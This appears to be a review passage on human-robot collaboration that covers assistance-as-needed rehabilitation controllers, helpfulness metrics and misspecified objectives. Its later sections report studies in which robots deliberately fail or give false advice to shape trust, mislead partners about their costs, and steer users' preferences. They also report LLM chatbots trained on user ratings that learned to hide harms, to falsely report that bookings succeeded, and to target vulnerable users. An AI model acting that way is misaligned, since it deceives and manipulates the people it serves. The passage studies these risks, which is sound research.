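In this version, all players share one reward, so nobody has a hidden bonus. The program also needs no recordings of people. But the reward has to be for more than influence alone. When the researchers directly rewarded players for handing things over, some passed objects back and forth without making any soup.

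Thirty people tested the program, ten alone and twenty in pairs. Participants were not allowed to talk. Each person or pair also played with two programs that had trained with a wide variety of simulated partners but had no steering bonus.

| Kitchen and team | With steering | Without steering, method MEP | Without steering, method GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
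| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The steering program was significantly better than both alternatives in only these two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. Both combinations require players to pass things along before anyone can score, so a program that encourages useful follow-ups can help more. The programs also differed in ways other than the steering bonus, and the human study can't separate these effects. In simulations of the Pipeline kitchen with three players, the learned programs did worse than a simple strategy the researchers wrote by hand. People still trusted their machine teammates less than their human ones.

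## Physical assistance and the loss of the person's own effort

When a robot hands someone a mug at a comfortable angle, its task is complete once the person has put the mug on the shelf. A robot that supports a stroke patient's arm also needs to help the patient learn to reach without it. If the robot moves the arm perfectly every time, the hand always gets to the target, but the patient may be no better at reaching afterwards.

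Helping someone perform now and helping them become able to perform therefore need different cost functions. If $e_i$ is the error in the $i$th movement, the two objectives could be

$$J_{\text{now}} = \sum_{\text{with robot}} e_i^2 \qquad\qquad J_{\text{later}} = \sum_{\text{without robot}} e_i^2$$

The robot can reduce $J_{\text{now}}$ by pushing harder, but it can reduce $J_{\text{later}}$ only through what the person learns, so it needs a model of learning. Nobody can measure the result until the help stops. Designers have often minimised something easier to measure, such as the current error plus the robot's force.

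### Whose error and whose effort

Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, classify physical interactions by what each partner minimises. They start from evidence that people moving alone try to keep both error and effort low. When two partners are physically connected, each one's cost function can also include the other's error or effort.

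| Interaction | One partner minimises | The other partner minimises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | Own error and effort | Own error and effort | A device holds up a heavy tool while a worker moves it sideways |
| Competition | Own error and effort, hindering the other if necessary | The same | Two children grab for one biscuit |
| Collaboration | Both partners' error and effort | The same | Two people shake hands |
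| Assistance ("master–slave") | Own error and effort | The first partner's error and effort | An exoskeleton amplifies its wearer's strength |
| Education | Student: own error and effort | Teacher: the student's error and the teacher's own effort | A therapist helps a patient to move |

In co-activity, each partner can do their own part without knowing what the other is doing. The other four kinds of interaction occur when at least one partner depends on the other. Jarrassé and colleagues also mention mutual assistance, a form of reciprocal altruism, but consider it rare.

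An assistant and a teacher both try to reduce the other person's error, but they try to save different people's effort. Reinkensmeyer, Burdet and colleagues (2016), in *Computational neurorehabilitation*, write this out for a trainer, who may be a therapist or a robot:

$$V_{\text{assist}} = \alpha e^2 + \beta u^2 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{teach}} = \alpha e^2 + \beta_t u_t^2$$

Here $e$ is the patient's error, $u$ is the patient's effort and $u_t$ is the trainer's effort. According to Reinkensmeyer and colleagues, a trainer who puts slightly more weight on effort than the patient does will help only when the patient can't manage alone.

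In a hypothetical example, a patient and a robot push a load that needs 10 units of force, and the error is the amount by which their combined push falls short. The patient minimises the squared error plus $\beta$ times the square of their own push. The patient and the robot each treat the other's push as fixed.

| What the robot minimises besides error | Patient's weight on effort, β | Patient's push | Robot's push | Shortfall |
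|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's effort | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Its own effort, with a weight of 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Its own effort, with a weight of 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

A robot that minimizes the patient's effort does all the work. If it minimizes its own effort instead, it leaves most of the work to a patient with a low $\beta$ and pushes harder when $\beta$ is high. The extra help is appropriate if $\beta$ is high because the patient is weak, but a patient who is strong enough and would rather not push has the same cost function and so gets the same help.

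Minimising one's own effort makes a partner do some of the work, but it doesn't guarantee that they do much of it. Jarrassé and colleagues found this in a simulation where a teacher and a student moved a one-kilogram mass together. They measured effort as squared force summed over time. With a hardworking student, the teacher's effort was 0.75 times the student's. With a student who gave little weight to error, it was 3.59 times the student's, so the student supplied only about a fifth of the total. The teacher's cost function was the same in both cases.

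### Deriving a robot that withdraws its help

Therapists use the term "assistance as needed" for giving a patient only as much help as a movement requires. In *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007) derived a controller that does this from a model of how people learn. They studied unimpaired people walking on a treadmill with a robot attached to the left leg. The robot pushed the leg upward during each swing, which made people step too high. They had to learn to counteract this "virtual impairment". The robot could also help by pulling the leg down.

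The model treats the leg as a spring with stiffness $K$. On step $i$, the foot is too high by $e_i$ centimetres, which depends on the impairment $I$, the robot's help $R_i$ and the person's muscle force $u_i$. Upward forces are positive:

$$K e_i = I + R_i + u_i$$

After each step, the person's motor system keeps a fraction $f_H$ of the previous muscle force and adds a correction against the last error:

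$$u_{i+1} = f_H u_i - g_H e_i$$

The researchers had found earlier that this rule minimises a combination of error, effort and change in effort. The forgetting factor $f_H$ is below 1, so the muscle force fades unless errors keep renewing it. The researchers estimated $K = 3.0$ newtons per centimetre, $g_H = 0.80$ newtons per centimetre and $f_H = 0.76$ from ten people's walking.

The robot minimises the next step's error and its own next force, with a weight $\rho$ on the force:

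$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_{i+1}^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,R_{i+1}^2$$

One extra newton from the robot changes the error by $1/K$. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero therefore gives $e_{i+1}/K + \rho R_{i+1} = 0$. Replacing $e_{i+1}$ with the spring equation gives

$$R_{i+1} = -\,\frac{I + u_{i+1}}{1 + \rho K^2}$$

The sum $I + u_{i+1}$ is the part of the impairment that the person isn't yet counteracting. Emken and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1, which makes the denominator 1.9, so the robot cancels about 53% of that remainder. It can't measure the next muscle force in advance, but it can predict it from the last error and its own last force. For a constant impairment, this turns the formula into

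$$R_{i+1} = f_R R_i - g_R K e_i - c_R (1-f_H)\, I, \qquad f_R = \frac{f_H}{1+\rho K^2}$$

The other two constants are $c_R = 1/(1+\rho K^2)$ and $g_R = (f_H - g_H/K)/(1+\rho K^2)$. The robot's rule has the same form as the person's. The robot keeps a fraction $f_R$ of its last force, which is 0.40 with these numbers, and adds a correction for error.

The following steps use the estimated constants and an invented impairment of 12 newtons. Errors are in centimetres, and forces are in newtons and act downward.

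| Step | Error alone | Person's force alone | Error with robot | Person's force with robot | Robot's force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Long run | 1.9 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The robot halves the first error and then pulls less as the person learns. But it never stops pulling, and because smaller errors leave the person less to learn from, they end up producing 4.1 newtons instead of the 6.3 they would have reached alone.

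### When the robot takes over

If $\rho$ were zero, the robot would minimise error alone. It would cancel the whole impairment on the first step, leaving no error to make the person's muscle force grow. Any positive $\rho$ makes $f_R$ smaller than $f_H$. Emken and colleagues conclude that the robot has to reduce its force faster than the person's motor system reduces its own. If the robot is slower, the person's force fades first, and the robot makes up the difference. In the invented example, raising only $f_R$ to 0.90 makes the robot settle at 13.4 newtons, which is more than the whole impairment, and the person stops opposing the impairment altogether.

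To reduce the help to zero, the researchers changed the controller to ignore errors within a person's normal step-to-step variation. For these errors, the rule becomes $R_{i+1} = f_R R_i$, so a force of 6.3 newtons falls to 2.5, 1.0 and 0.4 on the next three steps. If all the errors in the example count as normal variation, the largest is 2.7 centimetres, compared with 4.0 without help. In that case, the person's force eventually reaches the full 6.3 newtons.

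Ten people aged 23 to 39 tested both versions. Each adapted to the impairment alone for 100 steps, walked another 100 steps without it to lose what they had learned, and then walked with it again with the robot's help. The peak push was about 6% of their body weight. The researchers sometimes switched everything off for a single step to find out how much people had learned. Someone who had learned to press down against the impairment would then step too low.

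With either version, the first errors were much smaller than without help. The basic controller's force never fell to zero, and afterwards people stepped too low by slightly less than they had without help, although the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.30$). With the second version, the help faded to zero for all ten people, and they showed about as much learning as they had without help.

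Four of them also walked with $f_R$ set to 0.90. The robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the impairment, and they learned significantly less. The group was small, but the robot took over as the model had predicted.

The study tests the formula better than it tests therapy. The robot created the impairment, so the controller was given its exact size, which a therapist never knows. People adapted within tens of steps, whereas recovery from a stroke takes months. People also varied widely in $g_H$, with a standard deviation as large as the average, and anyone whose own forgetting factor was below 0.40 would not meet the condition for keeping the robot from taking over.

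### Slacking in therapy

Slacking means putting in less effort when a robot gives more help than the task needs. It can happen without a decision, as in the treadmill model, where a person's muscle force fades when the errors that sustain it disappear.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, describes how slacking could reduce what stroke patients gain from therapy. The model is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Too much help makes a task less challenging, a lack of challenge bores the patient, a bored patient puts in less effort, and less effort produces less improvement. It defines the amount of help as the robot's share of the force:

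$$a = \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{\lVert h + f \rVert}$$

Here $f$ is the robot's force and $h$ is the patient's. The value is 0 when the patient does everything and 1 when the robot does. By this measure, the basic treadmill controller in the example starts at 1 and settles at 0.5.

The diagram also shows benefits of help. Help can motivate patients by letting them succeed. It also lets them make larger and faster movements, which send more sensory signals back to the brain. A patient who can hardly move might get very little from practising without help. Balasubramanian therefore hypothesizes that motivation rises with help up to a point and then falls.

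The evidence that slacking reduces patients' gains comes mainly from work by Casadio and Sanguineti. They modeled the movements of stroke patients during robot therapy, using a model that included a term for how much each patient slacked. Patients with a larger slacking term improved less on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, a standard test of movement after a stroke. Severity could explain some of this correlation if the most impaired patients both relied more on the robot and had less capacity to recover. Reinkensmeyer and colleagues highlight a different result from the same model, that patients who retained more from one movement to the next had improved more three months after treatment. They say this result needs confirming in a larger group.

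The evidence is more consistent for the extreme case, in which a robot moves a completely passive arm. Research that Balasubramanian cites found no appreciable improvement in these patients' movement. But Balasubramanian's group also conducted a meta-analysis of studies that isolated the effect of robotic assistance, and found that assisted patients did better than unassisted ones by about 0.4 standard deviations. The meta-analysis covered only about 300 people, and the studies' results varied considerably.

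These findings are compatible if moderate help is useful and excessive help isn't. Patients may slack if the cost function penalises the robot's force too weakly, but some can't practise if it penalises that force too strongly. The size of the penalty may also matter less than other limits on recovery. A separate meta-analysis of 90 trials found that robot therapy improved Fugl-Meyer scores by only about two points on average, with no clear benefit for abilities such as lifting and carrying.

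### A wrist robot with adjustable help

The treadmill controller used the same average constants for everyone, whereas the controller in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) identifies a user's control strategy during the task and calculates the best reaction to it. In a differential game, the players' continuous actions determine how a shared state changes, such as the position of an object they both hold. In simulations and tests with people, the interaction was stable and the partners completed the task with little effort.

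Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*. They say that Li and colleagues' method assumes people plan infinitely far ahead, and that it can't identify a person's costs when there is no error in the task. Their own controller plans 1.5 seconds ahead and has an adjustable level of help.

They tested it on a wrist exoskeleton with a one-kilogram load. The wearer bent their wrist up and down to follow a moving line on a screen. If $\xi$ is the difference between the wrist's angle and the target, $\dot\xi$ the difference in speed, and $u_h$ and $u_r$ the turning forces of the person and the robot, the two cost functions are

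$$J_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \big(\theta_1 \xi^2 + \theta_2 \dot\xi^2 + u_h^2\big)\,dt$$

$$J_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \big(30\,\xi^2 + 0.1\,\dot\xi^2 + (1.5-\lambda)\,u_r^2 + (0.5+\lambda)\,u_h^2\big)\,dt$$

The assistance level $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the robot puts three times as much weight on its own effort as on the person's, which is close to the teacher's role in the taxonomy. At 1, the weights are reversed, and the robot is closer to an assistant.

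The robot estimates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which represent how much accuracy matters to the person compared with effort, from the last quarter of a second of movement. It then computes the Nash equilibrium of the game, applies the first command, and repeats the calculation 100 times a second. The equilibrium is quick to compute because the game involves one joint with approximately linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so Dragan's objection that equilibria take too long to compute doesn't apply here.

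In the first experiment, ten people actively followed the line for a minute and relaxed for a minute, in both orders. The estimate of $\theta_1$ rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped close to zero when they relaxed, so the robot could detect whether the wearer was active or passive.

Another 20 people alternated between trials with help, at $\lambda = 0.5$, and trials without it. With help, they used less force and followed the line more accurately. About 74% of the variation in $\theta_1$ was between people rather than within the same person, so individuals had fairly stable ways of sharing the work. Over successive trials, the person's force and the robot's became more closely correlated, but accuracy didn't change significantly between the first and last trials.

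The same 20 people also tried four levels of help in random order. As $\lambda$ rose, they pushed less and the robot pushed more. Their wrist muscles were also less active, so they were not just tensing opposing muscles against each other. Their position error was about the same at every level, so it was impossible to tell from how well they followed the line whether the person or the robot was doing most of the work.

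People kept working even at the highest level ($\lambda = 1$), although the robot could have done the task alone. But their individual differences mostly disappeared at this level. People who contributed more than others at one lower level tended to do so at the other lower levels, but not at $\lambda = 1$.

### How well game theory predicted people

The theory predicts the direction of these changes correctly, but it predicts the forces less well. Predicted and measured human torque differed by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because the model underestimated how hard people pushed. For comparison, holding the loaded exoskeleton level takes about 1.1 newton-metres, not counting the weight of the hand. Hafs and colleagues suggest that people were correcting errors caused by noise in their senses and muscles, which the model leaves out.

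They call the results compelling evidence that people control such interactions in a way that resembles game theory. Most of the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a person just corrects visible errors without considering the robot's strategy. That person would also push less when the robot has already removed most of the error. The experiments didn't compare the game model with this simpler one.

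The estimates of $\theta_1$ fell as the robot helped more. This conflicts with the theory, in which $\theta_1$ is part of the person's own cost function, so changing the robot's $\lambda$ should change how hard the person pushes but not $\theta_1$. Either people cared less about accuracy when the robot was taking care of it, or the model attributed to their preferences a change that had another cause. If they did care less, a robot that treats a person's costs as fixed will underestimate how much its help changes their effort.

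Hafs and colleagues propose that a robot could teach by starting with a high $\lambda$ and gradually lowering it, but they didn't test this. Their participants were young adults without impairments doing a task they could already do alone, so the study measured how people share effort, not whether they gain ability.

### A helpfulness score that rewards doing everything

The same problem can arise with household tasks. Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define a robot's helpfulness as the cost of a task when the person does it alone, minus the cost when the robot takes part. Normalised helpfulness divides this by the largest reduction that was possible:

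$$H_N = \frac{C_{\text{alone}} - C_{\text{team}}}{C_{\text{alone}} - C_{\text{best team}}}$$

In their example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie. With a robot working in parallel, the pie takes six. If the cost is the number of steps until the pie is ready, and six is the fewest the team can take, the robot scores 1.

The score changes if the cost counts only the person's own actions. If the person is busy for all six steps, the robot has saved them three actions, but it could have saved all nine by making the pie itself. It now scores a third, and it can score 1 only by doing everything. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot maximising this score would act like a lackey and encourage the person to be as lazy as possible. The argument assumes that both could do the task alone and that the person's waiting adds nothing to the cost.

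Freedman and colleagues suggest fixing this by giving waiting a cost. Suppose the robot would also need nine steps to make the pie alone, each step of waiting costs the person $w$, and each action costs 1. Leaving everything to the robot then costs $9w$ and sharing the work costs 6, so sharing is better only if $w$ is above two-thirds. However, they also question whether doing nothing should always have a cost.

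Adding a waiting cost also stops working as a remedy when the robot gets faster. If the robot can make the pie alone in five steps, leaving it to work costs at most 5, even when waiting is as costly as acting, so the robot should again do everything. A waiting cost makes the person take part only where that saves time, regardless of whether they learn to bake. The paper's experiments used simulated agents, so they don't show whether people would become lazier with such a robot.

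A robot that does all the work may be right for someone who only wants a pie. The score is misleading when the person also wants to be able to make one next week without the robot.

### Counting what the person can do afterwards

An objective can include later ability directly, by adding the errors in training to a weight $n$ times the error once the robot has gone:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{5} e_i^2 + n\, e_{\text{unaided}}^2$$

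A larger $n$ suits someone who will take many steps without the robot. The next table uses the treadmill model to compare several robots on this objective. Each robot helps for five steps against the invented 12-newton impairment, and then the person takes a step alone.

| Robot during the five steps | Squared errors in training | Squared error on the step alone | Best of the four when $n$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
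| Cancels all error | 0 | 16.0 | below 1.5 |
| Basic controller | 12.4 | 7.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Controller that ignores normal variation | 27.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 to 25 |
| Gives no help | 39.1 | 3.8 | above 25 |

The robot that performs best during training leaves the person no better prepared than someone who has never practised. Penalising the robot's force improves the person's later performance, but only as a by-product, because neither treadmill controller's cost function contains a term for what the person learns. Emken and colleagues acknowledge that their controller is optimal in a technical sense but not necessarily for learning.

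By this calculation, a robot designed only to improve later performance would give no help. It might even enlarge the person's errors, since Emken and colleagues had found earlier that people adapt faster when a robot does this briefly. They recommend assistance for tasks in which large errors are dangerous or discouraging. The sum of squared errors doesn't capture either problem, though a patient who falls or gives up won't benefit from the larger errors.

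The calculation also depends on how people learn. In the treadmill model, they learn only from errors, so any help that reduces errors slows their learning. Reinkensmeyer and colleagues describe an earlier model in which patients learn by repeating the right movement, because each repetition strengthens the link between a sensation and the correct response to it. In that model, assistance as needed produces more recovery than either practising alone or constant assistance. A robot designed around the wrong account of learning could therefore give too little help or too much, even if its objective measures the right thing.

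A robot can check its choice by occasionally withdrawing its help and measuring what the person does, as the treadmill researchers did when they switched everything off for single steps. A therapy robot could do this at the start of each session, when a few clumsy movements would do little harm. It could then optimise the person's measured unaided performance instead of inferring ability from movements it had helped to make.

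## What goes wrong when an influential robot has the wrong objective

A robot's objective is misspecified when its cost function leaves out or misweights something its designers or users care about, as with the therapy robot that cancels every error and the selfish car that cuts in. Any machine can have a misspecified objective, but a robot that predicts people's responses can also find ways to serve that objective by changing their behaviour.

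### Maximising trust instead of performance

Trust looks like a sensible thing to maximise, since people who distrust a robot tend to stop it or avoid using it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared this objective with maximising the team's performance. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object:

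| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In answers from 222 people online, trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and a failure reduced trust more when trust was high. People who trusted the robot more were less likely to step in, especially when it reached for the glass. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from whether the person steps in.

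In the tests with people, building trust was useful because the robot could do the job without failing. It began with the bottles, where people had little to lose, and left the glass until last. Its teams earned more than teams with a robot that ignored trust, both among 201 people online and among 20 who worked with a real arm. With the real arm, people stepped in 71% less often when it reached for the glass.

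Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth −7.8 on average, so the person should step in. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3.

The performance-maximising robot reaches for the fish can first, to find out how much the person trusts it. If they let it continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that they will step in when it reaches for the glass. If they step in at the can, their trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to fail.

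The trust-maximising robot starts with the glass because trust is lowest at the beginning. The person will probably step in then and never see the robot fail, and an early failure would do less damage. In 10,000 simulated runs each, the trust-maximising robot averaged a reward of −1.65 and the performance-maximising robot averaged −1.36. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and it was found only in simulations that used the learned model of people.

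The robot with the better score has a problem too, because it drops bottles to give people a false impression of its ability. Its reward has no term for honesty. The model assumes that people don't expect deliberate deception, but someone who discovered the trick might stop trusting anything the robot did. A robot that could talk could warn people that it is likely to drop the glass, but this arm couldn't speak.

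Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a similar incentive in simulation. A robot scouts buildings for threats and recommends whether a person should wear heavy protective gear. In one of the paper's two models of how people respond, those who don't follow the advice do the opposite. Suppose the robot has detected a threat and the person has a 20% chance of following its advice. They will wear the gear 20% of the time if the robot recommends it, but 80% of the time if it recommends going without. A robot that counts only time and injuries may therefore give false advice.

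The researchers' remedy is to give the robot a bonus for actions that increase trust, and to shrink that bonus as the mission goes on. In their model, trust grows when the advice turns out to be right, so the bonus favours honest recommendations. They report that it reduced the team's performance only slightly. But the incentive to give false advice depends on the assumption that people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends, and the study had no human participants.

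*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) aims for accurate beliefs instead of high trust. Its method helps the person and the robot learn each other's intentions and abilities. Both performance and trust improved in its experiments.

### When a robot gains from being believed

People usually assume that a robot's actions reflect its real objective. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, by Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh, shows how a robot can benefit from this assumption. In the paper's example, a robot and a person set a table over two turns. In each turn, only one of them can carry plates, up to a limit of two. Each gets a reward of 1 for every plate on the table at the end, minus the cost of their own effort. Carrying $u$ plates in a turn has a cost of $\theta u^2$, where $\theta$ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both values, but the person knows only their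 own.

Carrying a second plate adds 1 to the reward and $3\theta$ to the effort, so a sincere robot would carry two plates if its $\theta$ were below one third. Someone who sees the robot bring only one plate, and assumes it is sincere, concludes that carrying is harder for the robot than for them.

| What the person assumes | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
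| Knows the robot's real effort cost | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Takes the robot's actions at face value | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 by misleading the person, who loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot has an incentive to mislead because the person is uncertain about its objective and its reward leaves out the person's effort. If its reward subtracted both its own effort and the person's, misleading the person would lower its score from 2.4 to 1.8.

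A suspicious person would realise that the robot might be bringing only one plate to make carrying seem hard for it. This suspicion protects them better if they already have some idea of what the robot can do. If they had thought any $\theta$ from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, one plate would still persuade them to carry. If they had been fairly confident that carrying was easy for the robot, one plate would not persuade them, so the robot would gain nothing by pretending and would bring all four. A trusting person with the same initial confidence would still be fooled.

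Misleading someone doesn't always harm them. In a simulation where a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, the robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person to do more of the pushing. The robot and the person both had lower costs than when the robot always pushed towards the goal. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the wrong way wasted effort and could leave the robot worse off than a more straightforward one.

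Losey and Sadigh also tested ten people, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped. The other pushed the pendulum off balance at the start, because its designers also wanted people to take part. With the second version, people steered more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. Keeping it upright was one of the second version's aims, but people's agreement that the robot was trying to do so averaged 3.45 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the first version. They felt they understood both versions about equally well.

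The people were misled without realising it, but they may have steered more because a falling pendulum needs more correction, whatever they believed about the robot. The researchers wrote the unbalancing rule themselves, so the study doesn't show that an optimiser would find it. The added involvement could be useful in therapy, where too much help leads to slacking.

People had only five trials with each robot, which gave them little time to become suspicious. A robot's influence tends to fade over repeated encounters, but Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that robots kept more of it if they made their actions harder to anticipate. A designer who rewards lasting influence may therefore get illegible motion.

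### The same choice can be a mistake or a preference

A robot that tries to minimise a person's own costs can also do harm if it misjudges them. In the invented mug handover, the easier grip costs 1 now and 8 later in pose A, and 2 now and 4 later in pose B. A person who takes the easier grip whichever pose the robot offers may be greedy, overlooking a later discomfort that they will mind. Or they may value comfort now and not mind an awkward change of grip at all, so that their later cost is zero.

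| | Greedy | Values comfort now |
|---|---|---|
| Grip they take in either pose | Easier | Easier |
| Real cost of pose A | 9 | 1 |
| Real cost of pose B | 6 | 2 |
| Pose that helps them | B | A |

Watching more handovers wouldn't show whether the person is greedy. Both people choose by present discomfort alone, so they would choose any given grip at the same rate, even with noise in their choices. The robot can still account for its uncertainty by comparing average costs. If it gives a probability $q$ to the person being greedy, pose A costs them $1 + 8q$ on average and pose B costs $2 + 4q$, so pose B is better once $q$ exceeds 25%. The threshold is this low because correcting a preference that isn't a mistake adds 1 to the person's cost, while leaving a real mistake alone adds 3.

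Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the outcomes. An option succeeds with probability $\mu$. The person notices a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$, so the option seems to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

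If an option succeeds half the time, and a person recognizes every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, the option seems to them to succeed 70% of the time. They then behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can only guess which of the two it is watching, however long it watches.

An active test can sometimes detect a bias. Biechy and colleagues consider confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The machine makes the person's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with a strong enough bias and a confident belief keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a bias that hides some successes but never turns failures into successes, because people with that bias still see the forced failures correctly. It also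 requires the machine to deliberately make people fail.

These proofs concern observers that can't ask questions. A robot holding out a mug could mention that the mug is going on a high shelf. If the person then changes grip, they had probably overlooked the later discomfort. If they don't, they may not mind the discomfort, may be in a hurry, or may not have been listening.

### Changing what the person wants

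So far, the person's costs have stayed the same whatever the robot does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person's preferences at time $t$ are $\theta_t$, and the machine's actions can change them. The designer then has to choose which preferences to use when scoring each action. Three simple choices are the person's initial preferences, those they have at each moment, and their final ones:

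$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

Their first example is Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Her earlier request expresses a considered plan, but refusing her now would override a choice about her own life. An assistant that maximised her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she was truly satisfied with a diet she had once wanted to avoid.

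Another example is Bob, who objects to conspiracy theories but would come to like them if a machine kept showing them to him. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores 100. Three exposures therefore total 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A machine that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will make him like conspiracy theories whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

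| Preferences that count | Argument for them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The machine can't gain by making the person easier to please | It holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those at each moment | The person living through the moment should judge it | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final | People often judge better in hindsight | Converting Bob pays even with a single step |
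| Those they would have had without the machine | This allows for natural change | It rules out improving on that change, and the machine may still steer people away from it |

A machine that optimizes for someone's initial preferences may still change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he became one. A machine that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy at every step.

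The mathematics can't determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers as in Bob's case can describe influence that seems desirable, such as that of a therapy robot whose patient hates the first exercises and later values them. Most people would probably side with Bob's earlier self but with the patient's later one. To justify the difference, they have to judge how each person's mind changed, for example whether the patient had good reasons and could have stopped.

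Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives, because the machine has less time to benefit from changing a person. But it can introduce others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead favours clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust, which a recommender with a longer horizon can take into account.

### Assistants that people approve of

Some developers train chatbots on users' ratings, which is close to scoring the chatbots by each user's preferences at that moment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots this way with simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or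 tried to talk users out of travelling. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest.

These results concern what simulated users do and how they rate a reply, not lasting changes in what real people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring such changes. In the main trial, the researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with a model on weekdays for four weeks. They adjusted the models' internal activity to make some models friendlier and more personal and others more distant.

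In the first session, people rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage was only 4 points. Yet those who talked to friendlier models felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. Four weeks of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health.

So people came to want more of something they enjoyed less, and a designer who relied on early ratings would overestimate how much they would like it later. But Kirk and colleagues made their models friendlier directly, not by training them on approval. Their trial shows that a chatbot's manner can change what people want, and Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation. Neither study shows that training on approval changes real people's lasting preferences.

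Some developers have already found that approval is a poor target. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, says that users gave a thumbs-up mostly at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbots' developers decided not to optimise these ratings directly and used them only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

### Does influence make a wrong objective worse?

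Hong and colleagues warn about programs that steer people but have the wrong objective or are mistaken about the state of the world. They give the example of recommender systems that waste people's time and increase polarisation. They didn't run an experiment with a wrong objective, but a small calculation illustrates the concern.

Suppose a robot and a person each make five soups. One kind of soup is worth 40 and the other 20, and the robot and the person start out making different kinds. The robot can either leave the person alone or get them to make its kind.

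| | Robot has the right kind | Robot has the wrong kind |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves the person alone | 300 | 300 |
| Robot influences the person | 400 | 200 |

Without influence, one partner's mistake affects only half the soups. With influence, the team gains 100 if the robot is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. Influence is therefore worthwhile only if the robot is right more than half the time when the partners disagree. If a wrong choice could injure someone, the robot would have to be right much more often.

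Influence can also remove a safeguard, because a person who trusts the robot more is less likely to stop it. In the model by Chen and colleagues, someone who believes the robot has a 50% chance of moving the wine glass safely lets it try about 5% of the time. At a belief of 90%, they let it try 86% of the time. If the robot actually drops the glass nine times out of ten, this change in belief raises the average loss from 0.4 to 6.7.

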